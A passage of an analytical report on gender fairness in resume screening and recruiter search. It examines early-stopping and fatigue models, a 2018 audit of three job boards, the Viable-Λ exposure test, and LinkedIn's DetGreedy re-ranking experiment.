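So far the officer has judged every profile with equal care. The paper calls this officer the algorithmic screener and compares it with a "human-like" screener, who grows more tired with each profile.

In the 2023 version, fatigue lowers a profile's score by a fixed amount for each profile already read. Suppose the deduction is four points and the profiles are read in surname order. Adler keeps a score of 64 and passes. Costa drops to 63 and also passes. Dubois, a slightly better candidate than Adler, drops from 66 to 54 and fails, and the third place goes to Moreau.

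Even best-k now depends on the order. When the list is sorted by surname, Weber, the strongest of the eight, is read last, loses 28 points and finishes fourth with 62, behind Adler, Costa and Moreau. When it is sorted by application date, Weber is read first and wins easily. Reading the whole list keeps position from affecting the result only if the reader scores consistently to the end.

The 2025 version replaces the fixed deduction with a random error, drawn separately for each candidate, whose distribution depends on the fatigue built up so far. A tired officer can therefore be erratic without being stricter. If the errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points early in the session and 10 points late in it, a late place reduces a good candidate's ch

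ance of passing the threshold of 60. For a true score of 66, the chance falls from about 99.9% to 73%. A late place also helps weak candidates, and someone with a true score of 54 would see their chance of passing rise from 0.1% to 27%.

### The simulations

Alvarez and colleagues then ran both tasks with both kinds of screener under various settings, using computer-generated candidates and no applicant data from the company. In one setting from the paper's appendix, the screener must choose 20 people from a pool of 400. The scores come from a normal distribution centred on 1, with no scores above 1 and a spread of 0.05. If 0.05 is the variance, half the candidates score above about 0.85, so this is a strong pool. The protected group makes up 20% of the candidates and has a quota of 50%. The order of the candidates is unrelated to their scores.

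The human-like screener doing good-k makes a weaker selection. Much of the loss comes from stopping early and would occur without fatigue. With the settings just described and no quota, the best 20 of the 400 candidates would have an average quality of about 0.99. The first 20 to pass a threshold of 0.5 would average 0.83, and with a threshold of 0.8 they would average 0.91. A company that worries about missing strong candidates can recover a good part of the difference by raising the minimum requirements, though its screeners would have to read more resumes.

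In both tasks, the protected group's average share of the places equals its quota or its share of the pool, whichever is larger. (The appendix gives the smaller of the two, which must be a slip, since a 50% quota would then leave the group with 20% of the places.) Changing the quota did not affect how good-k performed relative to best-k. According to the appendix, theory already implies both results when group membership is unrelated to scores and order, so they confirm little more than that the simulation works as designed.

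The simulations do not measure whether similar candidates receive similar treatment. The paper argues that point from the model.

### Meeting a quota while treating equals differently

Fairness researchers distinguish *group fairness*, which here means that women and men get their intended shares of the places, from *individual fairness*, which means that similar candidates get similar treatment. A quota secures group fairness by counting the women and men selected, but it doesn't require the officer to judge each candidate carefully.

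For example, the officer might need ten women and ten men from a randomly ordered pool of 400 people, 80 women and 320 men, where half of each group is suitable. A suitable man appears every two or three profiles, so the officer finds the tenth at about the 25th profile. A suitable woman appears about every ten profiles, so the officer finds the tenth at about the 100th. The final list is balanced, but the average position is about 14th for the selected men and 54th for the selected women. At a minute per profile, the officer judges the selected men in the first half hour and most of the selected women after that.

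An officer who skips the remaining men once the ten places for men are full finishes after reading about 40 profiles. Even so, the officer reaches the selected women after an average of 29 profiles, about twice as many as for the selected men.

Alvarez and Ruggieri prove a general version of this. They divide the list into blocks with one woman and r men each. The woman is equally likely to be anywhere in her block, so on average the officer reaches her after (r + 2)/2 profiles, counting her own, and reaches the first man after (r + 2)/(r + 1), counting his. With four men to each woman, these averages are 3 and 1.2 profiles. The same holds for the second woman and the second man, and so on down the list.

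The proof is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the paper draws. It compares the first woman with the first man, and the tenth woman with the tenth man. In a randomly ordered pool, women are on average no further down the list than men, so an officer who reads everyone is equally tired, on average, for both groups. The difference arises because the officer takes the first ten from each group and women are scarce. The quota also helps women in this example. Ten of the 40 suitable women get a place (25%), compared with ten of the 160 suitable men (6%), so suitable women are four times as likely to be selected even though a more tired officer judges them.

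The more serious unequal treatment is within each group. A suitable man ranked 20th will probably get an interview, while an equally suitable man ranked 60th has almost no chance. A quota for men and women doesn't correct this.

How fatigue changes the officer's screening also affects the women who are selected. If the officer becomes stricter, the women who pass late in the session are stronger than the men who passed early. If the officer becomes erratic, more of the selected women will fall short of the requirements and may do worse at interview. Colleagues could then wrongly blame the quota for a problem caused by hasty screening.

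Alvarez and Ruggieri show that spreading fatigue evenly across the two groups may require different thresholds for each. If the officer reads the same number of women and men, the number to read from each group is k divided by the sum of the two groups' suitable shares. Suppose 25% of the women and 50% of the men are suitable and k is 20. The officer then reads about 27 of each and finds roughly seven suitable women and 13 suitable men. To select ten of each without reading more, the officer has to be more lenient with the women and stricter with the men, much as officers at the company already were.

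### Does screening really get worse with fatigue?

The paper assumes fatigue without testing for it, and evidence from other work is mixed. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) looked for it among nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before running the main tests, which few earlier studies had done. They expected tired nurses to fall back on their most common rating and to rate cases as more urgent. They compared nurses near the end of a morning shift with colleagues who had just started the afternoon shift, and calls before breaks with calls after them. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if it had the predicted effect.

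Evidence from university grading points the other way. Pei, Wang and Li, in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, found that work marked later received lower scores and more complaints from students. The grading software sorts students by surname, as the company's hiring software did, so students at the end of the alphabet scored lower. When graders worked from Z to A, students at the start of the alphabet scored lower instead, which is good evidence that the order caused the difference. The effect is small, though. The broadcaster KQED reports a difference of 0.6 points out of 100 between students with surnames starting with U to Z and those with surnames starting with A to E.

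A shift of that size would change the result only for applicants very close to the threshold. Stopping early deserves more weight than the paper's other mechanism. Its effect is far larger, because the officers never assess applicants further down the list, and it follows from the officers' observed behaviour without any assumption about tiredness.

Order can also matter in ways the model leaves out. Kessler, Low and Shan (2022), in *Lowering the Playing Field*, analysed an experiment in which 72 employers each rated 40 invented resumes with randomly assigned names and qualifications. A resume that came directly after a white man's scored 0.19 points lower on a ten-point scale, or about 4%, regardless of whose it was. Two identical candidates can therefore get different ratings because of who came just before them, even if the employer is equally alert for both.

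### What one company can establish

The simulations show that, under their assumptions, early stopping makes the shortlist depend on the order of the list, but they can't show how many applicants to this company lost an interview because of it. Finding that number would require knowing each applicant's position and whether the officer opened the profile. The company recorded whom the officers selected but not the scores the officers had in mind, so even its own records would not show how much quality it gave up.

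The observations show that both reading habits exist in one office, but a single company is weak evidence of how common each habit is elsewhere. The officers' yes-or-no judgments also fit good-k better than best-k, because best-k requires them to grade every applicant finely. The company had a partial safeguard, since HR went back to the candidates left over from screening if the interviews produced no suitable hire.

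The simplest remedy is to shuffle the pool for each vacancy. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026), which examined recruitment at a machinery manufacturer and a public university, lists reviewer fatigue and order effects as a hazard and suggests random order and split sessions. Shuffling keeps anyone from being at the bottom every time because of their surname. But someone still comes last for each job, and in a pool with few women the officer will still reach most of the selected women later than the selected men.

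Alternating women and men at the top of the list would deal with that second problem. In the pool of 400, the officer would find both the tenth suitable woman and the tenth suitable man after about 40 profiles, and each group would still get its ten places.

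## Three job boards audited for gender in 2018, and the data read again

When recruiters stop reading early, how much this disadvantages women depends on where the software ranks them. In *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2018) measured these rankings from outside on the American job boards Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder. They found that men ranked slightly higher than women with comparable resumes, and that men ranked higher overall in about a third of the occupations. A year later Christo Wilson, one of the four researchers, and new colleagues reanalyzed part of the data to see how far down each list a recruiter would have to read for the list to count as fair.

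### What the auditors collected

All three sites let recruiters search a database of resumes by keyword and filter, so they are sourcing tools. Chen and colleagues searched for 35 job titles, from bartender and labourer to pharmacist and software engineer, in each of 20 US cities. They analysed up to 1,000 people per search and reported a total of about 855,000 candidates.

The regressions in Chen and colleagues' supplement cover 521,783 entries from Indeed, 265,172 from Monster and 67,580 from CareerBuilder, which add up to almost exactly 855,000. That total therefore seems to count places in result lists, so it probably includes some people more than once, such as those who came up under two job titles. With 700 searches per site, an average search produced about 745 entries on Indeed, 380 on Monster and just under 100 on CareerBuilder.

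The researchers estimated each person's gender from their first name, as a probability between 0 (female) and 1 (male), which adds some error. When a test needed two groups, they counted anyone above 0.8 as a man and anyone below 0.2 as a woman, and left out the rest.

The data describe the search engines as they were roughly ten years ago. Le Chen had already used them in a doctoral thesis that Northeastern University accepted in May 2017.

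### Men's and women's ranks in the same search

The simplest measure is the *unconditional* gap, which is whether the men in a search rank higher than the women, regardless of qualifications. *Auditing for Bias in Resume Search Engines* (Balajiee, 2020) summarises a talk in which Wilson described the method. The group used the Mann–Whitney U test, which pairs every man in the list with every woman and counts how often the man ranks higher. If gender is unrelated to rank, the man should rank higher in about half the pairs.

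In the ten-candidate list from earlier (M M W M M W M W W W), the man is higher in 21 of the 25 man-woman pairs. A random shuffle of five women and five men would give a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 10% of the time, so the difference isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% cut-off. The test has much more power on longer lists. With 500 people, half of them women, men would need to be higher in only about 55% of the pairs for the difference to be significant.

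The group corrected for the number of tests because, at a 5% cut-off, testing 35 job titles would produce nearly two false alarms on average even if none had a real difference.

*Análisis jurídico de la discriminación algorítmica en los procesos de selección laboral* (Ramírez-Bustamante and Páez, 2020), a legal study of algorithmic hiring, reports that men ranked consistently higher in 12 of the 35 job titles. Chen's thesis, *Measuring algorithms in online marketplaces* (2017), reports significant differences on all three sites, "almost always to the detriment of female candidates".

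Twelve of 35 job titles is far more than chance would produce, but the count doesn't show how large the gap was in any of them. The test also weighs every position equally, so a man who overtakes a woman at position 900 affects the result as much as one who overtakes her at the top, although hardly any recruiter would notice the first case.

### Comparable men and women

Men might rank higher only because their resumes match the search better. To check, Chen and colleagues estimated the *conditional* gap, the difference in rank between men and women with the same visible features.

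The 2018 audit used a regression, a formula that predicts a candidate's rank from the features a recruiter can see. These included how many words of the job title and skills matched the search, education, years of experience and when the person last changed the resume. Each feature runs from 0 to 1. The model also gives every combination of job and city its own starting level, so it compares people within a search.

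The regression predicts the base-2 logarithm of rank. Rank 1 is the top, so a negative coefficient means a better rank. A coefficient of −1 for a feature would mean that having it in full halves a person's rank number, for example from 40th to 20th.

Chen and colleagues ran the regression on the top 100 and the top 1,000 candidates from each site, then repeated it on matched candidates only, for 12 models in all. To match candidates, they grouped people by job title, city, education and the other features, with experience and resume age in bands such as five to eight years or seven to 30 days. They kept only people whose group included someone of the other sex, which left between a quarter and a half of the candidates. Requiring exact matches, without bands, would have left fewer than 1%.

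The coefficient for having a male name was negative in all 12 models, ranging from −0.012 to −0.071, and statistically significant in 11. The table shows these coefficients as percentages beside the plain averages. A positive number of places means that women ranked lower than men. The conditional gap is the percentage by which a man's rank number is smaller than a comparable woman's.

| | Men's average rank | Women's average rank | Gap in places, everyone | Gap in places, matched | Conditional gap, everyone | Conditional gap, matched |
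|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indeed, top 1,000 | 457.9 | 454.6 | −3.3 | −3.0 | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Monster, top 1,000 | 384.8 | 410.2 | 25.4 | 5.4 | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| CareerBuilder, top 1,000 | 209.7 | 247.7 | 38.0 | 0.7 | 2.7% | 1.4% (not significant) |
| Indeed, top 100 | 49.7 | 50.2 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| Monster, top 100 | 46.2 | 46.7 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| CareerBuilder, top 100 | 38.6 | 40.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 4.8% | 3.7% |

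Even the largest conditional gap is small for any one person. If a woman is 30th on CareerBuilder, a man with the same visible features would be between 28th and 29th. A geometric reader who views 30 people on average would have about a 37% chance of seeing her and a 39% chance of seeing him. Balajiee notes that a lower rank could push women onto a later page of results. With 25 people per page, a 4.8% gap would move a woman from the first page to the second only if she came 26th.

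Other features affected rank far more than gender did. On CareerBuilder, a job title that fully matched the search improved a person's rank by a factor of about 2.4 over one that didn't match at all. On Indeed, predicted rank differed by a factor of about four between the resumes with the oldest and newest dates in a list.

The plain averages need more care because they mix searches of very different lengths. The middle candidate ranks 400th in a list of 800 but 30th in a list of 60. If more women appear in the long lists, their average rank will look worse even if men and women rank equally well within every list. This probably explains most of the 38-place gap on CareerBuilder, which falls to less than one place after matching on job, city and the other features. The features that affect rank can't account for much of the gap, because men and women there differed little in them.

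The reverse happens in Indeed's top 1,000. Women had the better average rank, even after matching, but the regression puts men slightly ahead. Both can be true because the regression uses the logarithm of rank, which treats the step from first to second as equal to the step from 500th to 1,000th. The result would fit a list in which men rank slightly better near the top and women slightly better further down. Recruiters mostly read the top, so the regression is the better guide here.

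The matched results are least informative about the strongest candidates, because people with an unusual combination of relevant skills are harder to pair up than people whose resumes contain none of the search terms. On Indeed, pairing lowered the average score for matching skills in the top 1,000 from about 0.05 to 0.004. The top-100 results have a different limitation, since they exclude any woman the search engine ranked 101st or lower.

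Chen and colleagues also checked how well the matched models reproduced each site's actual order. Most searches scored above 0.9 on a scale where 1 is a perfect copy. These scores are weaker evidence of a good fit than they seem, because a random order of 1,000 people would also score about 0.9 if relevance fell evenly from the first person to the last.

### What the auditors could not see

The conditional gap is what remains after accounting for the features the auditors could record, but the search engines may have used others, possibly including the wording of the resume. Chen and colleagues measured relevance by counting shared words, so a "software designer" scored 0.5 in a search for "software engineer", and someone who described the same work in entirely different words scored zero. If women and men tend to use different words for the same job, a search engine that uses the whole resume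 could rank them differently for reasons this measure doesn't capture.

A site's ranking might also depend on how often recruiters have opened a resume or how quickly the person answers messages. LinkedIn's ranking includes an estimate of whether someone will respond, which no outsider could have reconstructed from a results page.

The CareerBuilder results give some reason to suspect missing features. The auditors had only five features for that site, none of them about skills, compared with 11 for Indeed, and CareerBuilder had the largest conditional gap in the top 100. But three sites are too few to establish a pattern, and the auditors had 12 features for Monster, where the gap was about as large as Indeed's or larger in most of the models.

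A hidden feature could explain the gap without making it fair. Suppose recruiters open men's resumes more often, and the site ranks frequently opened resumes higher. The engineers could truthfully say that the formula doesn't contain gender, but the regression would still show a penalty for women because recruiters' preferences had lowered their rank.

The same question arises for features the auditors did see. On Monster, men in the top 1,000 had somewhat more experience than women in the same search. According to the regression, this difference in experience was worth about 2.3% in rank, nearly as much as the 2.9% conditional gap. Controlling for experience treats the part due to it as justified. An employer who needs experience may agree, but someone who thinks years spent caring for children shouldn't count against a candidate may not.

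For this reason, neither gap can replace the other. The unconditional gap is closer to exposure disparity as this report defines it, because a recruiter who stops early misses the women further down, regardless of why they rank there. The conditional gap is closer to measuring whether the site treats similar people alike. In the thesis, Chen proposed two ranking methods based on different definitions of fairness and examined the trade-offs between them. Removing the unconditional gap in an occupation where men's resumes match better would require ranking some women above men with stronger visible features.

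Chen and colleagues tested directly whether the sites used gender itself by posting pairs of resumes that were identical except for gender. Sapiezynski and colleagues report that the two resumes appeared in adjacent positions. This is much better evidence on this question than a regression, because nothing else differed between the resumes. According to Balajiee, the researchers also looked for signs that the sites extracted further information from the resume text and used it for ranking, and found little.

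The experiment can't rule out the indirect route, however, because a newly posted resume has no history of clicks or replies. If recruiters' behaviour pushes women down the rankings over months, two new resumes would still start out ranked next to each other.

Any audit of search results also misses people who never got into the database. Ramírez-Bustamante and Páez recount that in 2017 the Illinois attorney general wrote to six job sites, including these three, about possible age discrimination. Drop-down menus for dates had kept people born before a certain year from entering a resume.

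### Turning the question around

Chen and colleagues asked whether women ranked lower, without assuming anything about the recruiter. Sapiezynski and colleagues made their assessment depend on how far down the list the recruiter reads. Their Viable-Λ test searches for the reading behaviour under which a list would be fair. Λ (lambda) stands for the settings of the model of how the recruiter browses, and a setting is viable if it gives each group roughly its reference share of attention.

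They used the geometric model, which has a single setting, λ, the probability that the recruiter stops after any given candidate. For a list of n people, the calculation has four steps:

1. The share of attention that goes to position j is w(j) = λ(1 − λ)^(j−1) ÷ [1 − (1 − λ)^n]. The division makes the shares add up to 1.
2. Women's exposure, E, is the sum over all positions of w(j) times the probability that the person at position j is a woman. This keeps people with ambiguous names in the calculation, whereas Chen and colleagues had dropped them from some tests.
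3. The reference share, p, is the average of those probabilities over the whole list.
4. The distance between the two is z = (E − p) ÷ √(p(1 − p)/n), where the square root is the standard error, a measure of how much a share would vary by chance in a sample of n people.

If z is between −1 and 1, the list passes at that λ. The auditor repeats the calculation for many values of λ. If the list passes at none of them, it is unfair. If it passes at some, the auditor still has to check whether real recruiters read the way those values assume. If they don't, the list is unfair.

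In the ten-candidate list, p is 0.5 and the standard error is 0.158, so the list passes if women's exposure is between 34% and 66%. When λ is 0.1, women get 41% of the attention and the list passes, with z at −0.5. When λ is 0.5, they get 15% and it fails, with z at −2.2. The result changes at a λ of about 0.19, which corresponds to a recruiter who looks at between four and five of the ten people on average, so the list is fair by this standard only for recruiters who read further than that.

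A limit of two standard errors would allow 18% to 82%, so the list would pass for a recruiter who looks at only 2.3 people on average. The choice of tolerance therefore matters about as much as the choice of reader, at least in short lists. In a list of 100 people, half of them women, the limits are 45% to 55% at one standard error and 40% to 60% at two.

### The 412 lists

Sapiezynski and colleagues applied the test to one of the job boards. The searches there had produced 692 lists with at least one candidate, and the researchers kept the 412 lists with 100 or more.

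At one standard error, about 92% of the lists could count as fair for some value of λ, while 6% under-represented women and 3% under-represented men at every value (percentages are rounded). At two standard errors, all 412 lists could count as fair.

Sapiezynski and colleagues then fixed how far the average recruiter reads at nine depths, between 10% and 50% of the list. At every depth, more lists under-represented women than men. The further the recruiter read, the more lists passed. They stress that they meant to demonstrate a method, not to claim that the site is biased.

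The 92% can't include readers who read the whole list, because every list passes for them when the reference share is the list's own average. Some lists failed at every value tried, so those values must have stopped short of the full list. An upper limit of 50%, as in the second calculation, would be consistent with this. The 92% would have been higher with a higher limit and lower with a lower one.

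The standard error in step 4 is right for a reader who gives all n people equal attention. A recruiter who looks mostly at the first few people gives them most of the weight, and whether they are women or men is largely luck, so even a list in random order can fall well outside the tolerance. The next table shows how often randomly shuffled lists, which ignore gender, would pass. The results are nearly the same for any long list, whatever its share of women. Average depth here means 1/λ, the approximation that Sapiezynski and colleagues use.

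| Average depth, as a share of the list | Shuffled lists that pass at one standard error | Shuffled lists that pass at two |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 50% |
| 10% | 38% | 68% |
| 30% | 74% | 98% |
| 50% | 93% | More than 99.9% |

About 93% of shuffled lists would pass at the 50% depth alone, and virtually all would pass at two standard errors. The real lists passed at rates of 92% and 100%, so the headline result is almost exactly what a search engine would achieve by ordering people at random. It shows no sign of a large gender disparity for recruiters who read half the list, but it can't rule out a small one.

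The evidence of a disparity is that more lists disadvantaged one gender than the other. Chance alone should produce about equal numbers, but the split was 6% to 3%, or roughly 25 lists to 12. If the lists were independent, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 5% of the time. They probably aren't independent, since a quirk in how the site ranks pharmacists would show up in all 20 cities. The results at the nine depths aren't nine separate confirmations, because they reuse the same 412 lists.

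These results fit well with the regression. A difference of 2% or 3% in rank is too small to detect in a single list, where chance moves exposure by much more, but an analyst can detect it by pooling tens of thousands of candidates. Many lists that fail at shallow depths probably fail by chance. The women in those lists still lose attention, but women in other searches gain it. A consistent gap against women, however small, would not cancel out over many searches.

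### Do recruiters read that far?

Sapiezynski and colleagues call the range of 10% to 50% a reasonable assumption for a resume search engine, but they have no data on its users. Whether the range is reasonable depends on how long the lists are.

The job board isn't named, but Chen and colleagues' counts suggest it was Monster. CareerBuilder had only 28,289 entries in the top 100 positions, too few for 412 lists of 100. Indeed had so many that nearly all its lists must have reached 100. Monster's numbers fit, and they imply an average of about 620 people per list. A recruiter who views 10% to 50% of such a list sees 62 to 310 people.

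The recruiters whom Russell-Rose and Chamberlain surveyed examined a median of 30 results per query, about 5% of a list that long. Only around a quarter reported examining 100 or more. The whole assumed range is therefore too deep for most recruiters, and its deep end, where most lists pass, is the least realistic part. At a depth of 5%, even a random order would pass only about a quarter of the time. Nobody has published results for the real lists at that depth.

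Readers could easily misread the 92%. A list counts toward that figure if it passes at any one depth in the range, and different lists may pass at different depths. Recruiters would find 92% of lists fair only if they all read each list to a depth at which it passes. The share that passes at any single depth can't be higher than 92% and may be much lower. Under Sapiezynski and colleagues' definition, a list is also unfair if its viable depths don't match how people really read, but the case study lacked the data to make that comparison.

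Recruiters can shorten the list with filters. The Jobindex recruiters described earlier added them until they reached their preferred 50 to 150 results, whereas Chen and colleagues searched by job title and city. In a list of 100, the assumed range is 10 to 50 people, and the median of 30 falls in the middle. The assumption would therefore suit filtered searches, but the data don't include any. Filters might also change the gender balance, so the results for the long lists can't be assumed to apply to shorter ones.

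The cut-off at 100 candidates removed 280 lists, about 40% of the total. Many of these must have been short enough for a recruiter to read in full, so a candidate's position would have made little difference. Searches for less common jobs may therefore be fairer in practice than the 412 remaining lists suggest, as long as the search engine found the right people.

### Dating profiles and political news

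In the same paper's two other case studies, the direction of the disparity depends on the reader, but in the hiring case study it does not, at least between 10% and 50%.

One analysis concerns race on an online dating service. The researchers ran the same query every 15 minutes for a week and collected 672 lists of 100 profiles. They used software to guess race from photographs. Black people made up 13% of the 4,407 different profiles that appeared but 16% of the average list, so the lists clearly over-represented them relative to that pool.

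Relative to the 16%, more lists under-represented Black people than over-represented them for users who look at only a few profiles, but the reverse was true for users who view 30% to 45% of the list. White profiles held the first position in 54% of the lists but made up 48% of the average list, while Black profiles exceeded their share in most of the other high positions.

The dating service also reshuffled its results, and the more lists the researchers combined, the more often the total was fair. Biega and colleagues wanted to produce this same levelling over time deliberately. The job board analysis has one list for each job and city, so it can't show whether a woman who ranked low one day would have ranked higher the next.

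The other case study looked at political news in web searches, where a single result could change which way a list leaned. Almost all the results for "medicare reform" came from sources popular with Democrats, but the first was strongly conservative. The list therefore leans conservative for someone who mostly reads the top result, but liberal for someone who reads to the end.

For the job board, reading depth mostly changed how many lists failed, and women were disadvantaged more often than men at each depth tested. The paper's best-known conclusion, that one list can look biased in either direction, therefore comes mainly from the dating and politics data. The job board pattern could still reverse for a recruiter who reads less than 10% of a list, since the dating results changed direction among the shallowest readers.

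### Since 2018

No one appears to have repeated the audit on Indeed, Monster or CareerBuilder. In the closest successor, Behzad and colleagues audited LinkedIn's recruiter search from outside in 2025. That study covers a different tool and measures group representation in the first positions, so it can't show whether the 2018 gaps have grown or shrunk.

Kaya and Bogers come closer to the conditional question in their 2026 study of Jobindex. One of their measures, conditional demographic parity, requires that women and men who are qualified for a job have the same chance of selection. Chen and colleagues also held qualifications constant, but they compared positions only among people the search had already returned. A site that ranked women fairly within its results but returned too few of them could pass Chen and colleagues' test and fail Kaya and Bogers'.

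Limited access to data is one likely reason the audit has not been repeated. Kaya works at Jobindex and could use its logs, but outside researchers have to collect results through the recruiter's interface. Ramírez-Bustamante and Páez report that owners of job sites have tried to use the law to restrict such research, even when the information is public.

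## LinkedIn's own measurement and re-ranking of recruiter search

LinkedIn's engineers had the internal data that outside auditors of job boards lacked. In 2018 they compared the gender mix at the top of recruiters' search results with the mix of everyone each search had found. They then re-ranked the results for half the users of LinkedIn Recruiter, the company's paid search tool for employers. The gender mix of the top 100 results then almost exactly matched that of everyone found, but the change gave a much weaker guarantee for the first few places and none for people the search had failed to find.

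### Fit and willingness to reply

LinkedIn's search retrieves a pool of members and then scores them on fit and on willingness to reply. According to *Towards Deep and Representation Learning for Talent Search at LinkedIn* (Ramanath, Inan and colleagues, 2018), the recruiter's filters narrow more than 500 million members to a few thousand, and willingness means the likelihood that a member accepts an InMail, a message a recruiter sends through LinkedIn.

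*Talent Search and Recommendation Systems at LinkedIn* (Geyik, Guo and colleagues, 2018) explains the second criterion as a need for "mutual interest", since a recruiter gains nothing from an ideal candidate who never answers. The engineers would ideally predict job offers and acceptances, but they get that information late or not at all. Instead, they train the models on what recruiters do with the results and how candidates respond, and count a message with a positive reply as a success.

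Giving willingness too much weight can produce irrelevant results. KDnuggets' *How LinkedIn Uses Machine Learning in its Recruiter Recommendation Systems* (2020) reports that searches for dentists returned software engineers because the models favoured people who were looking for jobs.

It can also move one group down the list when the groups are equally qualified. Suppose a search finds five women and five men, and each group has one person with a fit of 0.9, one with 0.8, and so on down to 0.5. The men answer 30% of recruiters' messages and the women 24%. If the tool multiplies fit by the chance of a reply, the order is:

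M M W M W M W M W W

The best-qualified woman comes third, behind a man with a fit of only 0.8. The women get 17% of the exposure from a geometric reader with g = 0.5, and 43% with g = 0.9. This can happen even if the model has no data on gender, as long as it uses information that predicts replies and differs between women and men, such as how recently someone used the site.

MIT Technology Review (2021) reports that LinkedIn found its matching algorithms were referring more men than women for open roles because men often pursue new opportunities more aggressively. LinkedIn built a second program to counteract the effect.

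An employer can reasonably prefer people who will reply. But as with the job boards, recruiters' past behaviour could lower women's rank even if women replied as often as men, because recruiters could only message people they had seen.

### DetGreedy, one place at a time

LinkedIn kept its scoring models and re-ranked their results. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi preferred this approach partly because it works with any model, and partly because other information about a member can reveal gender even after engineers remove gender from the data. They called the algorithm DetGreedy, short for "deterministic greedy".

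DetGreedy starts from each group's share of the people who matched the search. If women make up 40% of them, the first k places must include at least 0.4k women, rounded down, and at most 0.4k, rounded up. The same rule applies to men, with 0.6k. The algorithm fills the list from the top, and at each place it does one of two things:

1. If a group would otherwise fall below its minimum, it takes the highest-scoring remaining person from that group.
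2. If no group would, it takes the highest-scoring remaining person from any group that is still below its maximum.

Suppose the best men score 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.82, and the best women score 0.84 and 0.80. Sorting by score would put four men first and one woman fifth. DetGreedy makes these choices:

| Place | Women allowed in the list so far | Who can take the place | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
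| 1 | 0 or 1 | Either | Man, 0.95 |
| 2 | 0 or 1 | Either | Man, 0.91 |
| 3 | 1 or 2 | A woman | Woman, 0.84 |
| 4 | 1 or 2 | Either | Man, 0.88 |
| 5 | Exactly 2 | A woman | Woman, 0.80 |

The first woman moves up from fifth to third, and the man with a score of 0.86 drops from fourth to sixth. The published algorithm compares scores across groups whenever either group can take the place, which is why a man takes fourth place here. Behzad and colleagues instead summarise the algorithm as always choosing from the most underrepresented group.

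Rounding allows a disparity at the top of the list. If the men always score higher, the pattern M M W M W repeats throughout the list. Women then hold exactly 40 of the top 100 places, so MinSkew@100, the skew of the worst-represented group, is zero. But women get only 16% of the exposure from a reader with g = 0.5, and 36% from one with g = 0.9.

The smaller a group is, the further down the ranking its first guaranteed place can be. A group that makes up 20% of the pool is guaranteed a place only by fifth position, and one that makes up 4% only by 25th, the last position on LinkedIn's first page. The candidate with the highest score always comes first, so a group that the model consistently scores slightly too low may never have a candidate in first place.

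### Why the guarantee covers only three groups

DetGreedy can break its rule only when two groups both need the next place to reach their minimum. Geyik and colleagues prove that this can't happen with two or three groups, as long as no group runs out of candidates.

With two groups, both would have to hold fewer places than their exact shares. That is impossible because their places add up to the length of the list, so if one group is short, the other must be ahead.

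With three groups, the third could be ahead while the other two are short. Its maximum keeps it less than one place ahead, so the other two are less than one place short combined. Adding the next place to the list raises their combined entitlement by less than one, so they are then less than two places short. They can't both need that place, because each would have to be at least one place short, or two in total.

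With four groups, two can be ahead of their share at once. Suppose groups A and B each make up 40% of the pool, and C and D each make up 10%. If a candidate from C and a candidate from D have the two highest scores, they take the first two places, and A and B are then both due the third.

This limit didn't matter for LinkedIn's first use, which covered only gender. It would matter if the company combined gender with age, since three categories of each make nine groups. Geyik and colleagues also designed an algorithm that can change its earlier choices and has a guarantee for any number of groups. DetGreedy was simpler to build, though, and in their simulations it kept higher-scoring people nearer the top.

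The deployed system applies DetGreedy twice, because LinkedIn scores candidates in two rounds and drops many of them after the first. If it re-ranked only at the end, it might have too few women left. For example, suppose 40% of the people retrieved are women, but only 200 of the 1,000 people who reach the second round are. The second round could then keep women at 40% only for the first 500 places.

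### The 2018 experiment

LinkedIn tested re-ranking for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users. A randomly chosen half saw re-ranked results, and the other half saw results in order of score.

| | Sorted by score | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew@100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| InMails sent | Baseline | Within 1%, not significant |
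| InMails accepted | Baseline | Within 1%, not significant |

A MinSkew of −0.259 means that the most underrepresented group had about 77% of the places its share of the pool would give it. After re-ranking, it had about 99%. A group due 40 of the top 100 places would have gone from about 31 to almost 40. The remaining shortfall is about what rounding would leave.

However, chance rather than bias could account for a third or more of the original shortfall of −0.259. MinSkew measures whichever group is worse off in each search, so it is negative on average even when gender has no effect on the order. If each search drew its top 100 at random from a large pool, the average would be about −0.09 with equal numbers of women and men, and about −0.11 with 20% women. Geyik and colleagues don't report how many searches underrepresented women and how many underrepresented men.

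The first row of the table is harder to interpret. Geyik and colleagues define a list as representative if every group meets its minimum at every depth. With equal numbers of women and men, a random order would meet this definition through the first 20 places in only about 1 in 1,000 searches. Yet 33% of searches passed without re-ranking, so many must have had few results or very few people of one gender, unless LinkedIn checked fewer depths than the definition requires. The MinSkew figures are better evidence of how much the lists changed.

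Recruiters received about as many positive replies after the re-ranking as before. This suggests that the candidates who moved up were not much less suitable or much less willing to respond.

But the number of messages sent is a weak measure of quality, because a recruiter who needs to contact 20 people may send about 20 messages whatever the order of the results. More importantly, the published results don't divide messages or replies by gender, so they show that re-ranking changed who appeared in the top 100 but not whether recruiters contacted more women. Many recruiters may not have looked at all 100 candidates, since those in Russell-Rose and Chamberlain's survey examined a median of 30 results. Geyik and colleagues say they found similar improvements in the top 25 and top 50, but they give no figures.

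The two halves of the experiment could also affect each other, because recruiters in both were contacting the same LinkedIn members. If recruiters in one half sent more messages to women, those women might have had less time to answer recruiters in the other half. Comparing the halves would then miss part of the effect on replies. LinkedIn judged the results good enough to extend the re-ranking to all Recruiter users worldwide.

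### Who counts as qualified

LinkedIn treats everyone who matches the recruiter's search as qualified and uses that pool's gender mix as the reference share. Geyik and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that it gives qualified women and men the same chance of ranking high, a standard they call *equal opportunity*. Their practical reason is that a recruiter who has looked up the gender mix of, say, sales associates in Anchorage, Alaska, will see the same mix in the results.

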